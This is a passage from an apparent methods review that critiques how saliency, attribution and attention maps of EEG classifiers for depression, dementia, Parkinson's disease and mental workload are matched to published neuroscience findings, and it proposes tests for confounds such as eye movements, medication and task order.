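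In contrast, *Resting-State EEG Correlates of Childhood Maltreatment and Depression* (December 2025) cites a review of 29 studies that found the asymmetry consistent and stable. *Predicting Depression Severity in Major Depressive Disorder Using Electroencephalography* (2025) compared 45 patients with 45 controls and found clear differences at all three frontal electrode pairs it tested. The multiverse analysis deserves more weight than any single positive study because it shows how easily one choice of analysis can produce a significant result. But most of its groups had only 20 to 30 people, so it can't exclude a small effect. *Group-specific associations among sleep quality, depressive symptoms, and frontal alpha asymmetry* (November 2026) still describes the reliability of the index as debated.

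Doubt about the finding weakens any match with it. Suppose again that a reader gives even odds that a network relies on activity related to depression, and that its map matches the literature with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.6 if it doesn't. The 0.9 takes the published finding for granted. If the finding is a false alarm, a network that relies on real signs of depression has no special reason to match it, and its chance of a match also falls to 0.6. With even odds on the finding itself, the chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, and the reader's belief after a match is

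$$\frac{0.5\times0.75}{0.5\times0.75+0.5\times0.6}\approx 56\%.$$

With an undisputed finding it would have been 60 percent.

### What a map can show of an asymmetry

Even if the asymmetry were undisputed, an unsigned scalp map could hardly confirm that a network uses it. For example, three networks could all base their score for "depressed" on alpha power at F3 and F4.

| What raises the score for "depressed" | Slope for log power at F3 | Slope for log power at F4 | Unsigned map |
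|---|---|---|---|
| More alpha on the left than on the right | +1 | −1 | F3 and F4 equally bright |
| More alpha on the right than on the left | −1 | +1 | F3 and F4 equally bright |
| More alpha on both sides | +1 | +1 | F3 and F4 equally bright |

The first network uses asymmetry in the direction the theory predicts, the second uses it in the opposite direction, and the third does not use it. Their unsigned maps are identical, so the frontal peaks that Ma and colleagues found for depression, at F3, F4 and Fz, would be consistent with all three networks.

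Data preparation can also remove the asymmetry before the recording reaches the network. Some researchers rescale each channel of each recording to the same overall spread. If the signal at F4 is weaker than at F3 by the same proportion at every frequency, rescaling makes the two equal and the index becomes zero. Only a difference in the share of alpha within each signal remains. The saliency map of a network trained on such data may still peak at F3 and F4, but the network can't be using the index in the formula above.

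Earlier studies also give little evidence of how the rest of the map should look. Kołodziej and colleagues checked 17 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and found that 12 had tested only one or two pairs of electrodes. Only four showed a scalp map of the effect. They also point out that an asymmetry at frontal electrodes can come from sources elsewhere in the brain that project unevenly to the two sides.

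### Beta power in depression

Beta power is a newer candidate. Heitmann, Siani and colleagues (2026), in *Resting-state EEG activity in depression*, reviewed 52 studies of people with a formal diagnosis of depression. Their main result is that patients have more beta power than healthy people. They registered their plan in advance and searched several databases, so their review is a better basis for comparison than a single study chosen after seeing a map.

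The meta-analysis by Heitmann and colleagues can be used to predict a frequency band and a direction of effect, but hardly a location. Some of its 52 studies averaged power over the whole head, and others tested particular regions. Where a study reported several regions, Heitmann and colleagues took the most significant result, which tends to exaggerate the pooled effect and combines different regions across studies. The definition of beta also varies, from 12 to 20 hertz in one study to 12 to 40 hertz in another.

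The patients and controls in these studies often differed in more than depression. In one study, patients averaged 55 years old and controls 36, and in another they averaged 45 and 30. Heitmann and colleagues also found that many studies did not control for medication or for anxiety, the condition that most often accompanies depression. Medication matters particularly for beta, because benzodiazepines, a common class of anxiety drugs, increase it. Mähler and Reichenbach, who reviewed 66 studies of resting EEG in depression, likewise suggest that differences between study populations may explain some of the conflicting results.

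Networks trained on raw EEG seem to use beta. In *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures*, Ellis, Lapera Sancho and colleagues (2024) trained three network designs on recordings of 30 patients and 28 controls, using 50 different splits of the participants. They deleted one frequency band at a time from the test recordings, and all three designs lost the most accuracy without delta or beta. In the two designs that allowed closer inspection, filters tuned to beta responded more strongly to patients, but the difference was significant in only 20 to 40 percent of the splits. The direction of this difference agrees with the meta-analysis, which makes the result more informative than a frontal map, although the networks' reliance on beta could still reflect medication.

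The same study showed much less about location. Two of the designs lost almost no accuracy when Ellis and colleagues deleted any single channel, so a map with a sharp peak at one electrode would wrongly suggest that these networks needed it. The third design did depend on particular channels, and deleting Cz could reduce its accuracy by 25 percent. Ellis and colleagues listed eight important electrodes for this design and matched them partly to MRI findings, including the density of white matter beneath them. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, contributes little to the EEG, so it is hard to see why a difference there should make the electrode above it important.

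### Five attribution methods on one depression classifier

In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) tested how much a depression map depends on the method that produces it. They used recordings of 70 patients and 70 controls from one psychiatric hospital, all made with the same type of machine, so differences between recording sites can't explain their results. They cut the first five minutes of each recording into two-second segments of 19 channels.

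Their network, InceptionTime, runs filters of several lengths in parallel to detect both short and long patterns. They divided the people into five folds and trained a new network for each, testing it only on people left out of its training. After averaging over each person's segments, the networks classified 91 percent of people correctly (82 to 96 percent across folds).

They then applied five attribution methods. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM use gradients. Occlusion sets a quarter of a second of one channel to zero and measures the change in the predicted probability. Permutation importance shuffles one channel between recordings and measures the same thing. The fifth method, DeepSHAP, approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory:

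$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the inputs in $S$. The formula averages the change in output from adding input $i$ over every order in which the inputs could be added. A two-second segment has 7,600 inputs, too many to try every order. DeepSHAP therefore uses the rules of DeepLIFT and averages over 40 reference segments from the training data.

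For every method, Šarčević and Frid took absolute values and averaged them over time, people and folds. They compared the resulting channel rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of channels:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Nineteen channels form 171 pairs, so each value of tau corresponds to a number of disagreements.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order, of 171 |
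|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients and permutation | 0.89 | 9 |
| Grad-CAM and permutation | 0.87 | 11 |
| DeepSHAP and the other methods | 0.36 to 0.44 | 48 to 55 |

The near-perfect agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it seems. Grad-CAM on the network's last inner layer can't score individual electrodes, so Šarčević and Frid added input times gradient. The ranking listed under Grad-CAM therefore probably comes from input times gradient, which is closely related to Integrated Gradients. The agreement with permutation is better evidence, because permutation uses no gradients and measures how the output changes.

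Šarčević and Frid attribute the difference between DeepSHAP's results and those of the other methods to the theory behind Shapley values. They may be right, but the methods also used different references. DeepSHAP compared each segment with other people's recordings, while Integrated Gradients started from a flat line or from noise. Integrated Gradients also used only correctly classified segments from patients, a restriction that Šarčević and Frid do not mention for DeepSHAP. To find out which difference matters, they could run both methods on the same segments with the same 40 references.

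The top of the rankings looks similar despite the low tau. Both DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients emphasise T4 (now called T8), T6 (now P8), O2 and F4, and the combined ranking of all five methods starts with T6, O2, F4, Fz and T4. A reader who saw only the brightest patches would conclude that the methods agreed, even though DeepSHAP orders more than a quarter of all channel pairs differently.

The scores are also spread over many channels. Šarčević and Frid report Gini coefficients between 0.19 and 0.23, on a scale where 0 means that all channels score the same and values near 1 mean that one channel has almost all of the total. If the scores declined evenly from first to last, a coefficient of 0.2 would give the top channel about 8 percent of the total, compared with 5 percent if all were equal. DeepSHAP has the lowest coefficient, which means its scores are the least concentrated, although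 the paper describes the low value as a sign of concentration.

Šarčević and Frid describe the maps as broadly consistent with earlier findings in frontal, temporal and posterior regions. Those regions include 16 of the 19 electrodes, all but C3, Cz and C4. They rightly caution that the maps do not establish biomarkers. Their combined ranking begins at the right rear of the head, while the map by Ma and colleagues peaks at the front, but the literature on depression is broad enough that both teams found support in it.

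Age could explain part of the result. Women with depression averaged 36.9 years and healthy women 35.9, but depressed men averaged 45.2 and healthy men 36.2. Since age affects the alpha rhythm, a network could use signs of age to recognise some of the depressed men. The controls also had to be free of psychiatric drugs, but the paper lists no such requirement for the patients. A map for women alone would remove most of the age difference and need no new recordings.

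### Slowing in dementia

In Alzheimer's disease, the EEG slows. Theta becomes stronger, alpha becomes weaker, and the alpha peak moves to a lower frequency. *PRiSE-EEG*, citing a 2018 review by Nardone and colleagues, adds that alpha rhythms at temporal, parietal and occipital electrodes become less synchronized with each other. Frontotemporal dementia has a less distinct EEG. It damages the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes, which can slow the EEG at a few sites rather than across the head.

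The Grad-CAM maps in *PRiSE-EEG* fit this description well. The highest scores are at temporal and parietal electrodes for Alzheimer's disease and further forward for frontotemporal dementia. The network still makes many mistakes, though its balanced accuracy of 58.75 percent on the three classes of the ADFTD data set is well above the 33 percent that guessing would give.

Ma and colleagues used the same data set and reached similar accuracy, but their maps for the two diseases were nearly alike. The other study's maps highlighted the back of the head for one disease and the front for the other, yet both papers report agreement with earlier research. The two networks may use different features, or they may be similar and Grad-CAM and the gradient may produce different maps from them. Applying both methods to both networks would show which explanation is right.

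The design of *PRiSE-EEG* may also help its maps look anatomical. Its first stage pools the electrodes into groups based on known brain regions and networks. Training can adjust these groups, but they largely keep their shape: the trained network's preference for electrodes inside a group over those outside it was 0.88, compared with 0.13 when the groups started at random. The Grad-CAM scores come from the end of the network, well after this pooling, so a bright patch shaped like the frontal region could partly reflect the designers' grouping.

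Slowing across the whole head is much better established than frontal alpha asymmetry, but it predicts almost no spatial pattern that a scalp map could match. If theta rose and alpha fell by the same amount at all 19 electrodes, a network that measured the ratio of theta to alpha at O1 would be as accurate as one that measured it at F3, yet their maps would peak at opposite ends of the head. Both maps would be consistent with slowing, and so would the map of a network that used eye movements. If every map matches, a match has probability 1 whatever the network relies on, so a reader who thought it 50 percent likely that the network relied on slowing should still think so after seeing the match.

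Real slowing is somewhat uneven across the scalp, and the two dementias differ in their front-to-back pattern. Because this spatial prediction is about the contrast between two diseases, testing it requires the gradient of the difference between their logits. For slowing itself, the useful test is a signed map by frequency, in which more theta should raise the dementia score and more alpha should lower it.

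Even that result would not be specific to the disease, because drowsiness, normal ageing and sedating drugs also slow the EEG. A network could distinguish patients from controls because the patients were sleepier during the recording, and its map would still show the increased theta and reduced alpha expected in Alzheimer's disease.

### Signed maps for Parkinson's disease and depression

Parkinson's disease slows the EEG too, particularly in patients whose thinking has declined. The other well-known finding is excess beta activity in the circuits that control movement. Much of the evidence comes from electrodes implanted in the brain, so scalp EEG will not necessarily show the same excess.

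In September 2026, *Separating Diagnosis from Disease Representation* presented maps that show both frequency and direction. The model first estimates activity in 46 brain regions from the scalp recordings. It then splits each region's activity into five frequency bands and measures how strongly each band's activity resembles itself after each of four delays. This gives 46 × 5 × 4 = 920 numbers per recording. The saliency of each number is the gradient of the "patient" logit with respect to that number.

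The depression data came from 24 patients and 29 controls, and the Parkinson's data from 100 patients and 49 controls. The maps describe the model with the 920 numbers, which was not very accurate. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient above a random control, was 0.62 for depression and 0.64 for Parkinson's disease, where guessing gives 0.5. A simple classifier of scalp frequencies did better for Parkinson's disease, with an AUC of 0.77.

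Averaged over regions and delays, the signed saliency was as follows. A plus sign means that raising the number raises the score for "patient".

| | Delta | Theta | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −1.40 | +0.73 | +0.77 | −0.72 | +0.33 |
| Parkinson's disease | −0.13 | +0.01 | +0.75 | −1.58 | +0.01 |

The paper describes the Parkinson's result as motor-cortex beta and calls it consistent with earlier research. The beta value is the largest in magnitude, but it is negative. If the numbers measured power, less beta would make the model more likely to predict Parkinson's disease, whereas researchers report excess beta in the disease. If the model had detected EEG slowing, theta would be positive and alpha negative, but theta is close to zero and alpha is positive. For depression, the delta and beta values are also negative, although earlier reviews describe increases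 in both.

These signs do not refute the earlier findings. The 920 numbers are computed after a network has processed the signal, and they measure how long a rhythm resembles itself, not its power. A model can also give an input a negative weight to correct for another input. For the same reasons, the beta value can't count as agreement with studies of excess beta. The two studies that the paper cites for beta measured different quantities, the coupling of beta with gamma in the motor cortex and the connection between the cortex and a structure deep in the brain.

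The regions match better than the bands. Of the eight regions with the highest saliency for Parkinson's disease, four are among the eight that the researchers had included for their role in movement. If the top eight were drawn at random from the 46, four or more would be movement regions only 2 percent of the time. For depression, six of the top eight are among the 22 regions included for that disorder, and a match at least that good would occur by chance about 10 percent of the time. Both percentages are too low, because estimates for neighbouring regions tend to rise and fall together. Even so, the Parkinson's map is one of the more informative matches for any of the three disorders, because the movement regions are few and the researchers chose them before the final evaluation.

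The paper's occlusion test set all of a region's values to zero and measured the fall in AUC. Its rank correlation with saliency was 0.59 for Parkinson's disease and 0.31 for depression. Squaring these correlations shows that saliency accounts for only about 35 and 10 percent of the variation in the occlusion ranking. Even the largest falls from removing a single region were small. Removing the left premotor cortex lowered the AUC for Parkinson's disease by 0.028, and removing the right dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lowered it for depression by 0.044. Neither fall would remain significant after correction for testing 46 regions.

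Occlusion removed all five bands of a region together, so it can't check the signs in the table. A separate test, in which the researchers scrambled the order of the bands, comes closer. This lowered the AUC for Parkinson's disease by only 0.024, compared with 0.079 when they scrambled the regions. If the model depended heavily on beta, scrambling the bands should have lowered the AUC more than it did.

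A more basic obstacle to matching saliency with published findings is that they measure different things. EEG studies usually report how patients and controls differ, while saliency measures the slope of the model's output, or how much it changes when a value changes slightly. *Separating Diagnosis from Disease Representation* calculated both for the same 920 numbers and found almost no correlation between them (−0.02 to −0.11). A number can differ strongly between groups but have little influence on the model, perhaps because another number carries the same information. To make the two comparable, researchers could multiply each number's slope by its difference between the groups, which estimates how much that difference contributes to the model's separation of patients from controls.

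The researchers also applied the depression model to 86 people recorded elsewhere with a different cap, 11 of whom had depression. It still ranked patients above controls fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72. But its scores had shifted, so its balanced accuracy at the original cut-off was only 55 percent. If most of the patients in a training set came from one hospital and most of the controls from another, a network could learn the difference between the hospitals' recordings instead of the disease.

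Medication is the most serious confound for Parkinson's disease. Levodopa, the standard treatment, reduces beta activity in the movement circuits, so a saliency map that highlights the motor cortex would agree with known neurophysiology whether the network had learned to detect the disease or the drug. Tremor is another difficulty because it usually occurs at 4 to 6 hertz and can cause movement artifacts in the theta band, where slowing should appear.

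Ma and colleagues left out the recordings made without medication. With these, researchers could train one network to separate unmedicated patients from controls and another to distinguish the same patients' medicated and unmedicated recordings. If the original map resembled the second network's map more than the first's, it would probably be showing the drug's effects.

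## Maps for mental workload and attention

Studies of workload and attention compare the same people in two conditions, so they avoid many of the problems in studies of disorders. A person's age, medication and skull are the same during mental arithmetic as they were at rest a few minutes earlier. If that person's theta power at Fz, on a log scale, is $a_i$ at rest and $a_i+\delta$ during the task, subtraction leaves only the effect of the task, $\delta$. The experiments are also cheap to repeat, and researchers have been running them for more than two decades.

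### Theta rises and alpha usually falls

As a task gets harder, theta typically becomes stronger over the middle of the frontal scalp, around Fz, and alpha becomes weaker over the parietal scalp, around Pz. The review *Applications of EEG indices for the quantification of human cognitive performance* cites about a dozen studies with this pattern. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes an index that combines the two changes,

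$$\mathrm{TLI}=\frac{P_\theta(\mathrm{Fz})}{P_\alpha(\mathrm{Pz})},$$

which one team found more sensitive to workload than either band alone.

The meta-analysis *EEG measures of cognitive workload* pooled 45 effect sizes from 24 studies with 723 participants. Its effect size, $g$, is the difference between high and low workload in standard deviations.

| Band | Effect of higher workload ($g$) | 95% interval | Accuracy from this band alone |
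|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | +0.68 | 0.41 to 0.95 | 63% |
| Alpha | −0.25 | −0.45 to −0.04 | 55% |
| Beta | +0.50 | 0.21 to 0.79 | 60% |

The abstract gives the upper limit for alpha as +0.04, which is probably a misprint for −0.04. The effect is described as significant, and the interval is symmetrical only if the limit is negative.

The last column is a rough calculation, not a result from the meta-analysis. If power is normally distributed in each condition and the two means are $g$ standard deviations apart, the best cut-off classifies a share $\Phi(g/2)$ of recordings correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An effect can therefore be well established across hundreds of people and still be of little use for classifying one recording from a new person, whose usual level $a_i$ the network doesn't know.

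The meta-analysis also found that results varied between studies and that journals may have favoured positive ones. Some of this variation depends on the task. *Cognitive state monitoring* cites an experiment in which a higher load lowered alpha but left theta unchanged while people memorised items, and raised theta but left alpha unchanged while they recognised them. Other studies found no link between workload and either band. *EEG Theta Power Activity Reflects Workload among Army Combat Drivers* reports that results from driving are few and inconsistent.

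Alpha can even rise with workload instead of falling. In *Using theta and alpha band power to assess cognitive workload*, twenty people took a test that airlines use to recruit pilots, with up to four tasks running at once. Alpha and theta both rose as the number of tasks went from one to three, and both levelled off when performance dropped. This may be because alpha has more than one role. *Interpreting neural decoding models using grouped model reliance* describes the hypothesis that changes in alpha protect the contents of memory from interference. If so, a task that relies on memory might raise alpha, while a visual search would lower it.

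Researchers also disagree about which EEG band tracks workload across tasks. *An evaluation of mental workload with frontal EEG* (Wong and colleagues, 2017) found that theta rose with difficulty in arithmetic, finger tapping, mental rotation and word recognition. But the study recorded from a single frontal channel, so it could not have detected a change in parietal alpha. In *Continuous decoding of cognitive load from electroencephalography*, models that used only alpha or only beta generalized from one task to another, while models that used delta and theta did much worse.

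Frontal theta is not specific to workload either. *Electroencephalography Based Analysis of Working Memory Load and Affective Valence* reports an experiment in which 24 people compared each item with an earlier one while they saw emotional material. Theta was higher under the heavier memory load and lower with negative material, and the two effects were almost the same size (eta squared of 0.28 for load and 0.27 for emotion).

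Beta needs particular care because it overlaps in frequency with muscle activity. *Enhancing Personalization and Effectiveness of Neurofeedback Therapy through Artificial Neural Networks* (Rogala, 2023) describes an experiment in which people tried to raise their beta activity using feedback from a computer game. Nearly half of them tensed muscles under the electrodes, often without noticing, although the trainers had told them to keep still and intervened when they moved. People who concentrate on a hard task may well do the same, so part of the beta effect in the table could come from forehead and jaw muscles.

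Theta at Fz is therefore the safest prediction for a workload map. Alpha at Pz is a reasonable second choice, but a rise in alpha doesn't prove that the network is wrong.

### Attention: posterior alpha and the P300

Attention to one side of the visual field weakens alpha at the back of the head on the opposite side. The pattern should therefore flip when people switch from attending left to attending right, which is an unusually sharp prediction. Ma and colleagues couldn't check their attention map against it because their network separated a task from rest. A study that did so would have to check that people kept their eyes still, because eyes tend to drift towards whatever a person attends to.

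The P300 is a response to an event rather than a change in a rhythm. When a rare target appears among other stimuli, the voltage over the central and parietal scalp rises and peaks roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds later. The response is hard to see in a single trial because the ongoing EEG is larger, so researchers average many trials, which reduces unrelated activity by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ trials.

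*PRiSE-EEG* presents Grad-CAM maps for a network that detects targets in a stream of images. For targets, the maps highlight parietal electrodes, which fits the P300, and left frontal electrodes, which is not typical of it. The paper rightly cautions that linking the maps to the P300 would require analyzing the waveform over time. The network receives five-second segments and its maps have no time axis, so a response at 400 milliseconds could look the same as one at 4 seconds.

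*Decoding P300 as a shared neural mechanism for oddball target detection* reports an analysis over time. The study averaged trials in groups of four and trained classifiers at time points 10 milliseconds apart, first within a task and then across two tasks, one with rare targets and one in which people updated their memory. A classifier that relies on the P300 should be near chance in the first 200 milliseconds and improve afterwards. If it does better than chance earlier, it is using something else, perhaps the appearance of the image.

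### Arithmetic against background

*PRiSE-EEG* also presents workload maps, based on the same mental arithmetic recordings that Ma and colleagues used. Its balanced accuracy was 82 percent, but the test set was small. The paper's split of the 36 people works out at 26 for training, five for validation and five for testing. The standard deviation over ten runs was 0.3 points. If all ten runs used the same five test people, this figure reflects chance in the training and does not measure how the network would do on five others.

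In the background condition, when people were not calculating, the map is brightest at Fp2, F7 and F8. During arithmetic it extends to temporal and parietal sites. The paper calls this shift broadly compatible with the role of frontal and parietal regions in mathematics.

A stricter comparison shows less agreement. The paper names eight highlighted electrodes across the two conditions: Fp2, F7, F8, C4, T8, P8, O2 and F4. These do not include Fz, where theta should rise, or Pz, where alpha should fall. P8, the only one with a P label, is a temporal site. Seven of the eight are on the right side of the head, which the established workload effects do not predict. The three frontal electrodes stand out when people are not calculating, whereas frontal theta rises when they are. A network could still treat low theta as a sign of rest, but the map doesn't show frequency or whether high or low values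 influenced the classification.

The accuracy is also higher than the usual effects would predict. If theta, alpha and beta varied independently, combining all three would separate the two conditions by $\sqrt{0.68^2+0.25^2+0.50^2}=0.88$ standard deviations, enough for 67 percent accuracy. Ma and colleagues reached 73 percent and *PRiSE-EEG* reached 82 percent. The brain effects may be larger here than in the meta-analysis, because arithmetic differs from rest more than a hard task differs from an easy one. But the networks may also be using something that the meta-analysis did not measure.

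One possible explanation is eye movement. *PRiSE-EEG* trained a shared network on 12 data sets at once, with a separate output layer for each. For one data set, the network had to label events in clinical recordings, and one of the labels was "eye movement artifact". The shared network was therefore trained in part to detect eye movements, and the workload layer could use that information. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on the arithmetic data alone, balanced accuracy fell from 82 to 77 percent. The drop could have many causes, but comparing the two versions' maps at Fp2, F7 and F8 would help test the eye-movement explanation.

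### Four networks on one memory task

Rogala and ten colleagues published a better-designed comparison in 2022. Their participants played a computer game in three sessions, two or three days apart, while 19 electrodes recorded the EEG. In some trials they had to hold a pattern in memory and match it later. In others they saw the same things but didn't need to remember anything. Because the two kinds of trial looked the same and came in random order, neither the picture on the screen nor the time within the session distinguished them.

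The team trained four networks to tell the two kinds apart. The baseline was a standard shallow network. Two others shared part of their design and received the signal already split by frequency, and one of these was also trained to identify the participants. The fourth was pretrained on clinical EEG and used contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to recognise altered versions of the same recording. The best accuracy was about 65 percent, with a Matthews correlation of 0.29 (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

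To find out what the networks used, the team perturbed the input. Schirrmeister and colleagues had introduced a version of this method in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization*. They randomly changed the amplitude $A$ of each frequency $f$ at each channel $c$, fed the altered signal to the network and correlated the changes in amplitude with the changes in the output $y$:

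$$r_{c,f}=\operatorname{corr}\big(\Delta A_{c,f},\,\Delta y\big)$$

A positive value means more power at that channel and frequency raises the output for the class. Rogala's team used the gradient of the predicted probability instead of a correlation, and shuffled labels to find which values could have arisen by chance. Both methods produce a map that shows the channel, the frequency and the direction of the effect.

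Three of the networks gave similar maps. More frontal theta, at 5 to 8 hertz, raised the score for a memory trial, and more parietal activity around 11 and 15 hertz lowered it. This matches the published pattern for theta and alpha in frequency, location and direction of effect. Such a match is much less likely to occur by chance than high saliency over frontal electrodes alone. The agreement among the three networks adds less evidence, since they were trained on the same recordings and two shared a design.

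The fourth network relied most on delta and theta at Fp1 and Fp2, and less on gamma at the front and back of the head. The team read this as a sign of eye movements and muscle tension, although they had already removed blinks and muscle activity from the recordings. Further checks ruled out the clinical training data as the cause. The four networks shared only some of their important features, and the team proposed further sanity checks of how robust each network's features were.

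The network that seemed to use artifacts was also the most accurate, so a researcher who trained several networks and published only the best one would have chosen it. Rogala concludes that its sensitivity to artifacts practically rules it out for medical use, although it might suit a device that people control by deliberate eye movements.

This conclusion also rests on plausibility. The team inferred eye movements from the location and frequency of the features, just as other researchers infer brain activity from a frontal map. The inference is probably right, since slow activity at Fp1 and Fp2 is typical of eye movements, but Rogala does not report that the team compared the network's output with a direct recording of the eyes.

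### Frontal cortex or eyes?

The map for arithmetic against rest raises the same problem. Its peaks are at Fp1 and Fp2, the electrodes closest to the eyes, but Ma and colleagues interpret it as frontal and parietal brain activity.

The front of the eyeball is positively charged relative to the back. When the eyelid slides over it in a blink, or the eye rolls upwards, the voltage at Fp1 and Fp2 jumps, often by several times the size of the normal EEG. Sideways movements affect F7 and F8 most, with opposite signs. People doing mental arithmetic may blink at a different rate or move their eyes differently from people at rest, and eyes can still move when closed. A network could therefore do well at telling arithmetic from rest without using any brain activity.

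The two readings lead to different predictions.

| Test | If the network uses frontal brain activity | If it uses blinks and eye movements |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Mainly theta, 4 to 8 hertz | Mainly below 4 hertz, with some spill into theta |
| Pattern across the scalp | Strongest at Fz, weaker at Fp1 and Fp2 | Strongest at Fp1 and Fp2, falling steeply towards the back |
| Remove eye components and retrain | Accuracy holds, and the frontal peak remains | Accuracy falls, and the peak at Fp1 and Fp2 fades |
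| Train on eye channels alone | Close to chance | Close to the accuracy of the full network |

Ma and colleagues published only enough detail to apply the second test, which favours eye signals as the explanation. If the network relied on frontal midline theta, Fz should have been brighter than Fp1 on the map, but it was not. Brain activity better explains the weaker scores at P3 and P4, so the network may use both eye and brain signals.

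Even this test is less direct than it looks, because they rescaled every channel to the same spread. If $x=\sigma z$, where $x$ is the voltage, $\sigma$ its spread and $z$ the rescaled value, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}=\sigma\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

Suppose blinks raise the standard deviation at Fp1 to 30 microvolts, while at Fz it is 10. If each channel is divided by its standard deviation before it enters the network, a network that gives a microvolt the same weight at both electrodes will have a gradient three times as large at Fp1. Blinks can therefore brighten the map at Fp1 even when they don't help the network tell arithmetic from rest. The network may also use Fp1 as a suppressor variable, to subtract blinks from the signal at Fz.

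Frequency would help to separate the two readings, but it isn't enough alone. A blink lasts about a third of a second, so most of its power is below 4 hertz and some reaches the theta band. Theta at Fp1 is therefore consistent with both readings, while delta there points to the eyes. Ma and colleagues kept everything from 0.5 to 45 hertz, and *PRiSE-EEG* kept everything from 1 to 100, so filtering removed little of the blink signal. Both teams could filter out everything below 4 hertz in the test recordings and measure how much accuracy drops.

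For the third test, researchers usually use independent component analysis, which splits a recording into components, each with a fixed pattern across the scalp. They then delete the components that look like eye activity. Neither paper describes this step. The recordings may have gone through it before their release, as public data often do, but the fourth network in Rogala's study shows that a capable network can find what such cleaning leaves behind. A deleted component can also contain some frontal brain activity, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the network was using eye activity. Deleting an equal number of other components would show how much accuracy the network loses from deletion in general.

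Training on eye channels alone is the simplest test of whether a network relies on eye movements, and the most decisive if accuracy is near chance. If electrodes beside the eyes can't separate arithmetic from rest, the network can hardly be using eye movements to do it. High accuracy is harder to interpret because it shows only that the information is available, and the full network might not use it. Ma and colleagues, Rogala and *PRiSE-EEG* report no such test. Both arithmetic networks took only the 19 scalp channels as input. Without separate eye channels, the average of Fp1 and Fp2 could stand in for blinks and the difference between F7 and F8 for sideways eye movements, although both would include some brain activity.

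### When rest always comes first

The arithmetic recordings have another weakness, which none of the four tests would reveal. Every participant rested first and calculated afterwards, so anything that changes over time, such as tiredness, familiarity with the laboratory or drying electrode gel, also separates the two classes.

Time spent on a task can have large effects. *The influence of mental fatigue on brain activity*, a meta-analysis of 21 studies, found that tiring mental work raised theta by 1.03 standard deviations and alpha by 0.85. Workload also raises theta, by 0.68, so a map that showed theta rising at Fz could reflect either fatigue or workload. Alpha distinguishes them better because fatigue raises it and workload usually lowers it. But alpha rose with workload in the pilot recruitment test, so a rise in alpha would not prove fatigue.

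A single minute of arithmetic is unlikely to tire anyone much. Ma and colleagues balanced the classes by using only the last 60 seconds of rest, which also keeps the gap between the two conditions short. Drowsiness may be the greater concern. People who have sat still for several minutes are often sleepiest just before the task begins, so a network could learn to recognise waking up instead of calculating.

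The existing recordings allow a partial check, because the rest period lasted longer than the 60 seconds that Ma and colleagues kept. Researchers could train a network to distinguish early rest from late rest, since participants did no arithmetic in either. If the network does well and its map also peaks at Fp1 and Fp2, time or drowsiness could explain much of the original map. New experiments can avoid the problem by alternating rest and arithmetic, or by mixing the conditions at random as Rogala's team did.

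## Attention weights inside EEG models

Many recent EEG networks contain a transformer, the design used in large language models. A transformer computes numbers called attention weights every time it runs, so researchers can plot them without choosing an attribution method. These weights are unrelated to the mental attention that the Shin2018 task requires.

### How attention combines tokens

From each token $j$, a transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query with every key and mixes the values accordingly:

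$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},\qquad y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The weights for each $i$ are positive and sum to 1. An attention map plots them as a grid, with a row for each token that the layer updates and a column for each token it draws on.

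The map leaves out the values, which matter just as much. In this example, the token with the largest weight contributes almost nothing:

| Token | Score $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$ | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 0.70 | (0.01, 0) | (0.007, 0) |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.20 | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | (0, 5) | (0, 0.5) |

Token 1 would be by far the brightest on the map, but most of the output comes from token 3, the dimmest. The large weight on token 1 still affects the output, because it leaves only 0.3 for the other two tokens. Without token 1, their weights would rise to 0.67 and 0.33, and the output would more than triple. A network can therefore put weight on an empty token to reduce how much the other tokens contribute.

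Language models seem to give large attention weights to some tokens that contribute little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, fed 992 Wikipedia passages to the language model BERT. The marker that separates passages received very large weights but contributed little, because its value vectors were small where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation was only −0.06 for ordinary words, so the problem is worst for the tokens that stand out most. Plotting the length of the weighted value vector $\alpha_{ij}v_j$ instead of the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ corrects this. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) notes that many papers have interpreted the weights without this correction.

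### Which attention maps have a place on the scalp

*Integrating Biological and Machine Intelligence* (2025), a review of attention in EEG models, distinguishes weights over channels, time and frequency. What each token represents determines whether these weights can be compared with findings about the cortex.

| What the weights belong to | Findings they could be compared with |
|---|---|
| Pairs of time steps | None about location |
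| Single time steps (pooling weights) | The timing of a response, such as the P300 |
| Frequency bands | Changes in a band, such as theta |
| Single electrodes | Scalp maps |
| Pairs of electrodes | Studies of connectivity |
| One electrode during one short period | Scalp maps, after summing over time |
| Learned mixtures of electrodes | None, unless the mixtures can be traced back to electrodes |

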